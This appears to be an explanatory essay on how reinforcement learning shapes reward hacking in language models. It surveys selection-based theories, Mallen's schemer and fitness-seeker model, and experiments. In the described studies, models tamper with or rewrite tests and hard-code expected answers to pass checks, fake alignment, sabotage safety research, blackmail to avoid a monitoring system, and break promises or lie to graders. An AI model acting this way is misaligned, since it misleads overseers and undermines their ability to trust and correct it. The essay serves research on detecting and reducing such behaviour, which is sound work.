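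Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if two components both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. This happens because the gradient has an extra factor of *p*, which gives the more common component a larger update. Most offices lack this feature, and under the replicator equation the ratio between the two components would stay the same. With the ordinary gradient, a small difference at the start can lead to very different shares for two forms of cheating that work equally well, or for an honest and a dishonest method that score equally well.

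Mroueh's analysis of GRPO contains an even purer case of selection. Developers often penalize a policy for moving too far from the starting model. Mroueh assumes that each round of training finds the policy that best balances reward against this penalty. That policy multiplies the starting probability of every successful attempt by one number and that of every failed attempt by another. So if an honest program and a dishonest one both pass the tests, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. An attempt that was impossible at the start remains impossible.

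A network is not explicitly divided into components, however, and its overall rate of cheating does not show whether it contains any. A model that cheats 10 percent of the time might contain one component that always cheats, active in 10 percent of attempts, and another that never does. Or it might have a single way of working that occasionally produces cheating. Giving the model two chances to cheat in each attempt could distinguish these cases. The first model would take both chances in 10 percent of attempts and never only one. The second, if it cheated independently at each chance, would take both in 1 percent of attempts and exactly one in 18 percent. Only the first model resembles a population of distinct individuals whose shares can change.

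Even that resemblance is imperfect, because the components share the network's weights. An honest person's departure from the sales office does not change the character of the people who stay, but an update that makes one component more common can also change how that component and the others behave. When that happens, training combines selection with behavioral change, and the two can interact as they did in the office. Barzdukas and colleagues say only that the mixture remains a good approximation under certain circumstances. The next section describes an experiment that tests one such case, with two components called Alice and Bob.

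Developers also practice selection in the literal sense. They may save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at several points during training, or train several versions, and then release the one that performs best on their tests. If four of five versions tamper with tests and the developers release the fifth, selection has removed the cheating without changing any individual model. If the developers judge the versions by the same flawed tests, they may instead choose the version that cheats most effectively.

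Some learning systems involve both selection and behavioral change. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026) study simulated agents, which could represent small robots, that copy one another. When two agents meet, the one with the higher reward is more likely to pass on its policy, and small random changes keep the policies varied. The policies undergo selection, while the agents that adopt them change their behavior. The same thing happens when scientists imitate a more successful laboratory. Ordinary language model training involves no such copying, although the equations for the two processes are closely related.

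### Does reward act as an incentive?

Ringer (2022) argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that in the basic form of reinforcement learning, only the training program uses the reward, and the model never receives anything. Ringer says people misunderstand this because they picture a dog that likes biscuits and learns to sit to get another. Ringer instead compares the process to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

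Ringer uses this comparison to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent ignored the coin and kept going right. Training had rewarded every policy that ended at the coin, including one that simply went right. That explains the result, which would be puzzling if one assumed that the agent wanted the coin or the reward for reaching it.

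For the same reason, Ringer thinks that worries about deceptive AI often combine two different processes. In the first, human evaluators may approve a misleading answer because they do not notice the problem, and training then makes similar answers more common. This requires no intention to deceive. In the second, training may favor a model with its own goal closely related to the evaluators' approval, and such a model might deceive them on purpose. The second process is possible, but using reward does not guarantee it.

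Ringer's essay restates part of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot is processing information about the trash, the can and its own arm, and the update strengthens the computations that led to the successful action. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced computations aimed at getting it pressed.

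Turner argues that training need not eventually produce a system that wants reward, even if it keeps whatever earns reward. Evolution, he points out, kept whatever helped genes to spread, yet people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes as widely as possible. Selection for one thing is also selection for everything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when trash goes into the can, one that cares about trash does just as well as one that cares about reward.

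Turner and Ringer agree that reward need not become something the model wants, but they describe training differently. Ringer recommends thinking of it as selection. Turner finds that approach useful mainly for suggesting what might go wrong, and prefers to ask which computations a reward strengthens, which is closer to describing a reinforced habit. Both argue against assuming that a model responds to reward as an incentive. Their arguments don't settle whether training is selection or habit formation, because neither requires foresight.

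They also don't imply that trained models will refrain from cheating. A model can learn to rewrite tests because doing so was rewarded in training, without aiming for a high score. Turner's argument is about systems that would choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and a model that tampers with tests may or may not be one of them.

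### Objections to the selection view

The comparison with breeding dogs leaves out how training determines each change to the model. A breeder relies on random differences between puppies and keeps the ones that obey, without needing to know why some dogs sit. A policy gradient method calculates how a small change in each weight of a single model would affect the probability of the attempts the model has just made, and changes all the weights accordingly. This is more like a surgeon repeatedly adjusting one dog's brain after watching what it does. The replicator equation doesn't capture this difference because it tracks only the shares of behaviors, and would be the same for either process.

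A policy that would earn more reward than any other may still never appear in training, because training changes the weights in small steps. Suppose a model can score 1.0 by editing the tests that grade it, but an incomplete edit crashes the tests and scores zero. A model that makes only incomplete edits will learn to stop, so it may never make the complete edit often enough for training to reinforce it. Evolution has similar limits. Saying that training selects for cheating may therefore mean either that cheating would earn a high reward or that training is likely to produce it, and the first does not imply the second.

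Ringer's contrast with an ordinary dog is also less sharp than it looks. A dog may sit because it expects a biscuit, but the biscuit also strengthens whatever the dog has just done, by changing its brain in ways it does not have to understand. The dog can keep sitting long after the biscuits stop. Biscuit training thus includes a process that needs no foresight and happens within one animal. CoinRun is equally easy to explain this way, since a dog that always found its food on the right could also get into the habit of turning right.

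A more important objection is that a model can learn what earns reward even if it never receives any. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the model will get, and the two networks sometimes share weights. Language models can also learn what earns reward before reinforcement learning begins, because developers train them to predict large amounts of text, some of which discusses tests, grading and AI training. A model given a programming task may therefore be able to infer how the training program will score its answer.

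If thinking about the scorer leads to higher scores, training will make such thinking more common. Turner's essay gives the example of a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, and who may then come to act more often for the sake of the reward. In 2022 Turner assumed that such thoughts would be rare early in training, but had not yet analyzed models trained on text first. Turner has since accepted that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still does not expect it.

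The two routes can therefore operate at different levels. Training may strengthen a habit of working out what the scorer rewards, or select a component policy that does so. The model can then respond to incentives it has never encountered, much as a steep bonus may attract people who then look for every way to earn it. A later section describes experiments in which researchers tell models what earns reward and observe whether their behavior changes.

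### Mallen's behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to combine these ideas in the behavioral selection model, published in December 2025. The model divides an AI system into cognitive patterns, meaning any computations that affect what the system does. A pattern may be as simple as closing every bracket in a program or as ambitious as pursuing a long-term plan. A pattern's influence depends on how much and how often the system's actions would change without it.

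Training increases a pattern's influence when the actions it causes earn reward. Mallen draws a causal diagram to predict which patterns will matter after the developers release the system. In a simple case, an action affects whether a program passes its tests, the tests affect the reward, and the reward affects how much influence the pattern has after release. That influence can have further consequences in the world. Patterns tend to gain influence if the actions they cause help get them selected. Mallen identifies three classes of motivation that can do this equally well.

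- Fitness-seekers want influence after release, or something that leads directly to it. The most familiar kind is a reward-seeker, which tries to work out what will earn the highest score.
- Schemers want something that their influence would make possible, such as power over events long after training. They seek high scores because they expect to need that influence later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together earn high scores. One might consist of a drive to make tests pass in programming tasks and a drive to please the user in conversation.

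The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge would all tamper with a test if that were the best way to raise the score, so they could behave identically during training. The fitness-seeker is like an employee who invents sales to earn a bonus, and the schemer is like one who invents sales to become a manager and then rob the company. Both respond to incentives, while the kludge is more like a set of reinforced habits. The same selection process can favor any of the three, so we cannot tell whether a model acts with foresight just from knowing that it arose through selection.

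The differences should appear when circumstances change. If developers begin to reward honest failure, a reward-seeker that knows about the change has a reason to stop tampering at once. A kludge may keep tampering until further training weakens the drive behind it. A schemer may behave well until it has an opportunity it values more than a good score.

The motivation that developers intended does not always earn the most reward. A model that wants to follow their instructions will refuse to tamper with a test, so it misses out on reward whenever tampering would have worked. The intended motivation can still keep a great deal of influence over behavior if it was common at the start of training or if the model seldom tries anything else. Mallen does not expect training to find the behavior with the highest possible reward, partly because current models often never try the forms of cheating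 that would earn it.

When several motivations would earn the same reward, reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Schemers might be more likely because many different long-term goals could make a system scheme. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer also has to keep track of why it wants a high score and when to stop pursuing one. If training never gives it a reason to stop, this extra reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of how much weight it deserves.

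Mallen acknowledges several limits of the model. It represents all of training in one diagram, but the order of events may matter. A system that loses reward for crude cheating early on may never try a subtler form that would have succeeded. Developers also test systems and discard or retrain the ones they dislike. This may remove a reward-seeker that reveals itself, but it can favor a schemer that recognizes the test. A less capable schemer may not recognize the test, or may misjudge how its actions will affect its chances of release.

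Mallen has since written that the most important omission may be reflection. A capable system could examine its own motives and change them for reasons that have little to do with past rewards. It might also acquire new motives after training. If copies of a system can write to a shared memory, one copy could record a way around a test and the others could adopt it. Cheating would then spread without any change to the weights, so a developer who compared saved versions of the network would find no trace of it.

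## Experiments on whether training amplifies cheating already present in a model

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among behaviors a model already has, the cheating it produces should depend on what the model could do before training. Researchers can test this by planting a behavior in a model, rewarding it and watching what else changes.

### Alice and Bob

In July 2026, Barzdukas and colleagues reported an experiment on a model with two component policies, which they called Alice and Bob. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, each labeled A or B. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels, so neither set was harder.

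The researchers created this mixture with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. They used four examples for each of 375 questions, showing how Alice and Bob would respond under each label. Every response began with the speaker's name. Afterward, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

Reinforcement learning then used 480 questions, all labeled A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, regardless of the name. By the end, the model almost always responded as Alice. Over five runs, its average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on those labeled B.

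This is selection, because training changed how often the model responded as Alice or Bob but not how either one behaved. The clearest sign is that accuracy on B questions fell to zero, even though this stage included no B questions and so never penalized the model for answering one. If the model had become better at answering questions, its accuracy should have risen under both labels. Instead, it responded to B questions as Alice, who had always refused them. When the researchers rewarded answers to B questions, the model came to respond as Bob, and accuracy on A questions fell to zero.

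If Alice answers about 60 percent of A questions correctly and goes from giving half of the responses to giving all of them, accuracy should double from 0.30 to 0.60. The reported rise was smaller. Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy by always taking the model's most probable next word, which seems to exaggerate small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs where they sampled words according to their probabilities, accuracy did rise from 0.30 to 0.60.

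They repeated the main experiment with three other models, including a much larger version of Gemma.

| Model | Accuracy on rewarded questions | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

The result does not depend on the names. In another version, one component reasoned in English and answered only A questions, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. Rewarding correct answers to B questions raised the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese from 40 to 95 percent, and accuracy on A questions fell from 55 to 11 percent. The reward depended only on the final answer, so reasoning in Chinese became more common because the component that earned the reward used it.

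A version with three components shows the limits of selection. The components answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones, so none answered questions labeled 2027. At first the 2024 component gave 78 percent of the responses. After training on 2025 questions, the 2025 component gave 81 percent, and after further training on 2026 questions, the 2026 component gave 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

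The 2026 component could also answer 2025 questions, so it would have received as much reward in the first round as the 2025 component. But it was only a third as common in the examples, and it ended up with the smaller share. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would have stayed at three to one, leaving the 2025 component with at most 75 percent. Its actual share of 81 percent is weak evidence of the extra advantage that the ordinary gradient gives to whatever is already common. The evidence is weak because the model may not have started with exactly the proportions in its examples.

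Barzdukas and colleagues built these mixtures by hand. Their experiments show that training can work by selection, but they don't show that ordinary models contain such distinct components. An ordinary model's output also doesn't indicate which component is responding. Alice and Bob refuse questions rather than cheat, but the same process could apply to cheating. If a component that tampers with tests also lies to users, rewarding the tampering would make the lies more common, even if no reward depended on a lie.

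### Fewer than 200 bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating that had entered the training data by accident. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the solution, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the checking program to accept anything. The researchers also checked every solution against the original puzzle, but this check did not affect the reward.

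Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by having it imitate a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts at the puzzles from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and those attempts passed too, so about 1.2 percent of the examples (fewer than 200) showed cheating.

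Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating o4-mini, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. After imitation, cheating also became common in models that had not learned it before. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started near zero, peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts during training, and exceeded 96 percent in a final evaluation. Both models solved fewer puzzles honestly as their cheating increased.

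Khalifa and colleagues write that all the models learned to exploit the test, but in their results the rate of exploitation stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B.

The most informative comparison removed the cheating examples and then applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model hardly cheated and eventually solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The small number of bad examples, rather than imitation in general, therefore caused the cheating in this model.

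The researchers also gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each, with cheating in 5, 10 or 20 percent of them. If training were pure selection, cheating would take longer to become dominant when it started from a smaller share, but it still would. Llama 3.2 3B fits this prediction. It ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time in all three cases, and took longer when fewer examples showed cheating. The two Qwen models fit less well. When 5 percent of the examples showed cheating, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent cheating, well below its level with more cheating examples.

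The method of cheating also depended on the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checking program, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had learned to cheat without any examples, so bad examples are not necessary for cheating to develop. It always changed the target. In one attempt, it failed to make 57, wrote an expression that equals 175, and changed the target to 175.

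Susceptibility also varies with the task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that reinforcement learning led all four open models they tested to exploit loopholes the models had earlier learned about from documents. One of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, had hardly cheated in Countdown-Code.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4 percent in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 percent after all its training, and from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another AI model classified the solutions as cheating or not. Human reviewers usually agreed with its labels, but not always, so the exact rates are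 uncertain.

Here the models cheated mainly by writing the expected answers into their programs, rather than by the demonstrated trick of rewriting the tests, so an increase in that trick alone cannot explain the result. Training may have selected a broader tendency to pass tests by any means, or it may have changed how the model behaves in general, and the rates fit either explanation.

Cleaning the examples, which resembles screening applicants, worked best of the remedies that Khalifa and colleagues tried. Subtracting reward when the model tampered, which resembles changing the bonus, kept cheating on the puzzles below 20 percent, and the largest penalty reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent. Written warnings also suppressed cheating but badly hurt honest performance, and with the stricter warning the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

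### Does training create abilities or make them more frequent?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it could not already do. They mostly study this with math problems, whose answers are easy to check. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation, which makes behaviors within the model's reach more common, from creation, which extends that reach. They define reach as what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, since softmax gives every output some probability.

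Elicitation can easily look like creation. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best balance between reward and penalty satisfies

log(*q*ₐ/*q*ᵦ) = log(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ) + (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/β

where *p* is a behavior's probability before training, *q* is its probability afterwards, *R* is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, and cheating earns 0.5 more than honest work. With β at 0.1, the best balance has the model cheating 13 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, the figure is 96 percent. A modest change in one setting can therefore make a rare behavior seem to have come from nowhere.

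The usual test of reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the base model, meaning the model before training, can solve a problem when given many attempts, training has probably made an existing solution more frequent.

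Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model. They found 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next word, but solved after reinforcement learning. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts per problem | Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model |
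|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model solved all 29, so none of these gains required a new ability. But this was not a severe test. The base model already succeeded on nearly a quarter of its attempts, which suggests many of the problems were well within its reach. The test also counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning was wrong.

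In a related model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from the model learning to put its answer where the grader would look for it. The share of answers that were correct in any format changed much less at first, but longer training raised it from 30 to 41 percent. They conclude that short training mostly elicits abilities the model already has, while longer training can add some reasoning.

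Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve when it has many attempts. In earlier work, Yue and colleagues found that base models solve as many problems as their trained counterparts when both have enough attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 20 percent of the time, and training raises one rate to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 20 to 45 percent. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

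In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training can nevertheless create abilities by making a model more reliable at the steps they require. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30 percent of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. There is about a 73 percent chance that 128 attempts would all fail. If training on simpler problems raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to about 17 percent, and eight attempts will usually include a correct solution.

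To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems that needed two to five operations. They report that training enabled the models to reach solutions they couldn't reach before. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

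The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues agree that training amplifies steps the model can already take, but they count a complete solution as new if the base model practically never produced one. The same ambiguity applies to cheating. Tampering with a test may require finding the right file, understanding the grading program and making an edit that does not crash it. A developer who sees no complete tampering in 128 attempts by the base model cannot conclude that training has nothing to amplify, because the model may already be able to take each step. Complete tampering could also occur in up to about 2.3 percent of attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence limit when it appears in none of 128.

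Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report evidence that is harder to assign to either side. They studied 120 problems from AIME, an American math competition, on which reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next word or word fragment differed. These substitutions made up only about 4 percent of the text but raised the success rate to 18.4 percent, about nine-tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" produced 35 percent of the gain by itself.

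The base model could thus write nearly all of a successful solution, but it needed help at a few points where it would normally have chosen something else. Zhang and colleagues tried making it favor its most probable solutions more strongly, using a method that aims to raise the probability of each solution to the fourth power and then rescale. On the competition problems, this brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable next word.

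This counts against the idea that training only makes a model more confident in what it already prefers, but not against selection by reward. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 20 percent of the time and a popular wrong one 30 percent of the time. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power, to model greater confidence, changes their ratio from 2:3 to 16:81, so the correct solution becomes rarer. Rewarding correct answers makes it more common.

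Du and Zhang both used models that were far smaller than the leading ones and had gone through much less reinforcement learning. Their results support amplification as a common effect of short training on small models, but provide little evidence about what longer training can add.

### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

In the experiments described so far, the cheating spread only to other programming tests. But in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded them for either. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes and reproduces this result.

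Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways around the tests. Some runs learned to cheat, and by the end of training they did so almost every time. The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could gain a larger role at a firm by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct increased in the runs that had learned to cheat, but not in the others.

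Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of spread in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three are researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit others with the basic idea. Language models first learn to predict text, which requires them to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training elicits and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to users. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example also provides evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

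Suppose the model initially treats the Assistant as 98 percent likely to be conscientious and 2 percent likely to be malicious. A conscientious Assistant would hide a security flaw in 1 of every 100 programs, and a malicious one in 50 of every 100. One example of a hidden flaw raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 50 percent, and a second raises it to about 98 percent. This calculation has the same form as selection, because each character gains weight according to how well it predicts the examples. A malicious character would also do many other harmful things, so training on insecure code could lead a model to say that it wants to harm people, as Betley and colleagues found.

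Marks and colleagues think that treating training literally as such a calculation goes somewhat too far. Their account also includes behavioral change, since training can alter the Assistant's character as well as select it.

The best evidence for the account comes from changing the requests in the training examples while keeping the responses the same. If users ask for insecure code, training on that code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Writing it on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully people. Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting.

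A 2025 study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, by a different Wang and colleagues, found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in models trained into broad misconduct. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased misconduct, and weakening it reduced misconduct. These results suggest that training drew on a kind of character the model had already learned to represent. However, Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns left over from earlier training easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

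Their main examples are insecure code and wrong medical advice, not cheating learned through reinforcement. Jose and Stastny provide a closer test. When they instructed the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct stayed at about the level of models that had never cheated, as the persona account predicts. This result may not hold for every model, though, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

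Another of Jose and Stastny's results fits the account less well. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. According to Marks and colleagues, such statements should shape the Assistant much as examples of its conduct do. The documents seemed to work at first, since the model defended cheating when questioned, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

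Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily undo an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In support of this, models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did adopt those views once they learned to cheat. This explanation is consistent with the persona account, but one would not have predicted the failure from it. The result also shows that a model's stated view of cheating is a poor guide to how further training will change the model.

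### How much of a model's behavior the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one extreme view, the language model only simulates the Assistant, and any goals belong to that character. On the opposite view, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, so it could stop playing the role. On an intermediate view, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

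They illustrate the switching mechanism with a model that can play two characters, one with knowledge up to 2025 and one with knowledge only up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The better-informed character could learn to lie, which would be behavioral change. Or the model could switch to the less-informed character whenever the Olympics came up, which would be selection. The answers would be the same, but under selection neither character would have lied, so a developer who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

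Some observations suggest that training affects more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a harmless math task and a request for help in poisoning a city's water. They asked the model to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. 88 percent of the time, the model wrote that the coin had landed on the side for the math task, and 1 percent of the time it wrote that the coin had landed on the side for the poisoning request. Across many versions of the test, the model that Claude was trained from typically gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences might have affected how the model writes other characters, or the language model itself might have acquired those preferences.

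More reinforcement learning could make the account less accurate. Programs that start with no knowledge of human text can learn to play superhuman chess and Go from reward alone, so goal-directed behavior does not have to come from an imitated character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded training after text prediction, but they think it plausibly could become less useful in the future.

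## Experiments on whether trained models respond to what they believe is rewarded

In the sales office, salespeople who were acting to earn the bonus would stop as soon as they heard it had changed, but those acting out of reinforced habit would not stop right away. Researchers can look for the same difference in a model by changing what it believes about the reward, without rewarding or penalizing anything it does.

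*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on early versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, which is whatever process scores its output.

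### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, as Jose and Stastny did. Stating a belief in the prompt would have been easier, but some of the beliefs were unlikely, such as that OpenAI's leaders care about quotation marks in code, and a capable model might have seen the statement as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports using about 4,600 documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and blog posts. The documents described what graders or other people prefer, but not AI models acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied that behavior. The training consisted of predicting text and involved no reward.

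The first attempts changed one belief at a time and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that wanted to help users could similarly assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

The final version therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

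gap = share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share when users prefer them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. A model with a fixed habit would use them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero, and a model that cared only about users would have a negative gap. The researchers repeated the test with quotation marks and error handling. None of these choices makes code more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to please someone. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law, which they expected to matter least to the model.

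To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They point out that gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and that this copy had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more informative than the size of any one gap.

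### Four stages of o3's training

The researchers took four checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each, covering every pair of authorities, every coding feature and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When two of those three conflicted with each other, the gap changed much less. Later training therefore made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any authority the documents described. The growth varied by task. On coding problems that came with a moral dilemma, the researchers estimate only a 17 percent chance that the gap between the grader and users grew at all.

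They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant it access only if it promises never to use the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

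| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before seeing any documents, but it almost stopped lying after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A salesperson who cheats for a bonus would react the same way on learning that cheating no longer earns it. The model became more honest even though it had also read in other documents that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

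Rewarding a model for cheating also seems to make it more responsive to beliefs about reward. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where both learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain the increase.

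### Doubts about the measurement

Training on documents is a less precise intervention than an announcement, because it can change more than the intended belief. After reading the documents, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited test files in only 2 percent of attempts, no more than the original model did. But it still passed an impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original, by writing programs that gave the expected wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly compare models' other behavior before and after this training.

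The late checkpoint might also have followed the grader more often simply because it recalled the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, it mentioned their contents in about 11 percent of the attempts with the longest reasoning, compared with 1 percent for the early checkpoint. When the researchers counted only attempts in which the model recalled the documents correctly, the gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets, which weakens the check.

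A related difficulty is that the models' written reasoning mentioned the grader far more than anyone else. A model that considers only the grader has not weighed the grader's wishes against those of users. In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint did consider both sides. It wrote that OpenAI's leaders treat any lie as a failure and that an honest answer would fail the tests, and then it lied.

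The researchers also stated the preferences in the prompt, which tests for an immediate response more directly because no training intervenes. With the statement in the user's message, the early checkpoint's choices shifted toward the grader by 56 points when the grader's rival was users and by 50 points when it was the leadership. The late checkpoint's choices shifted by 69 and 48 points. Both checkpoints responded immediately, although the prompt usually had to tell them to think about each party's preferences. Some of this shift may be ordinary obedience, since a stated preference resembles an instruction.

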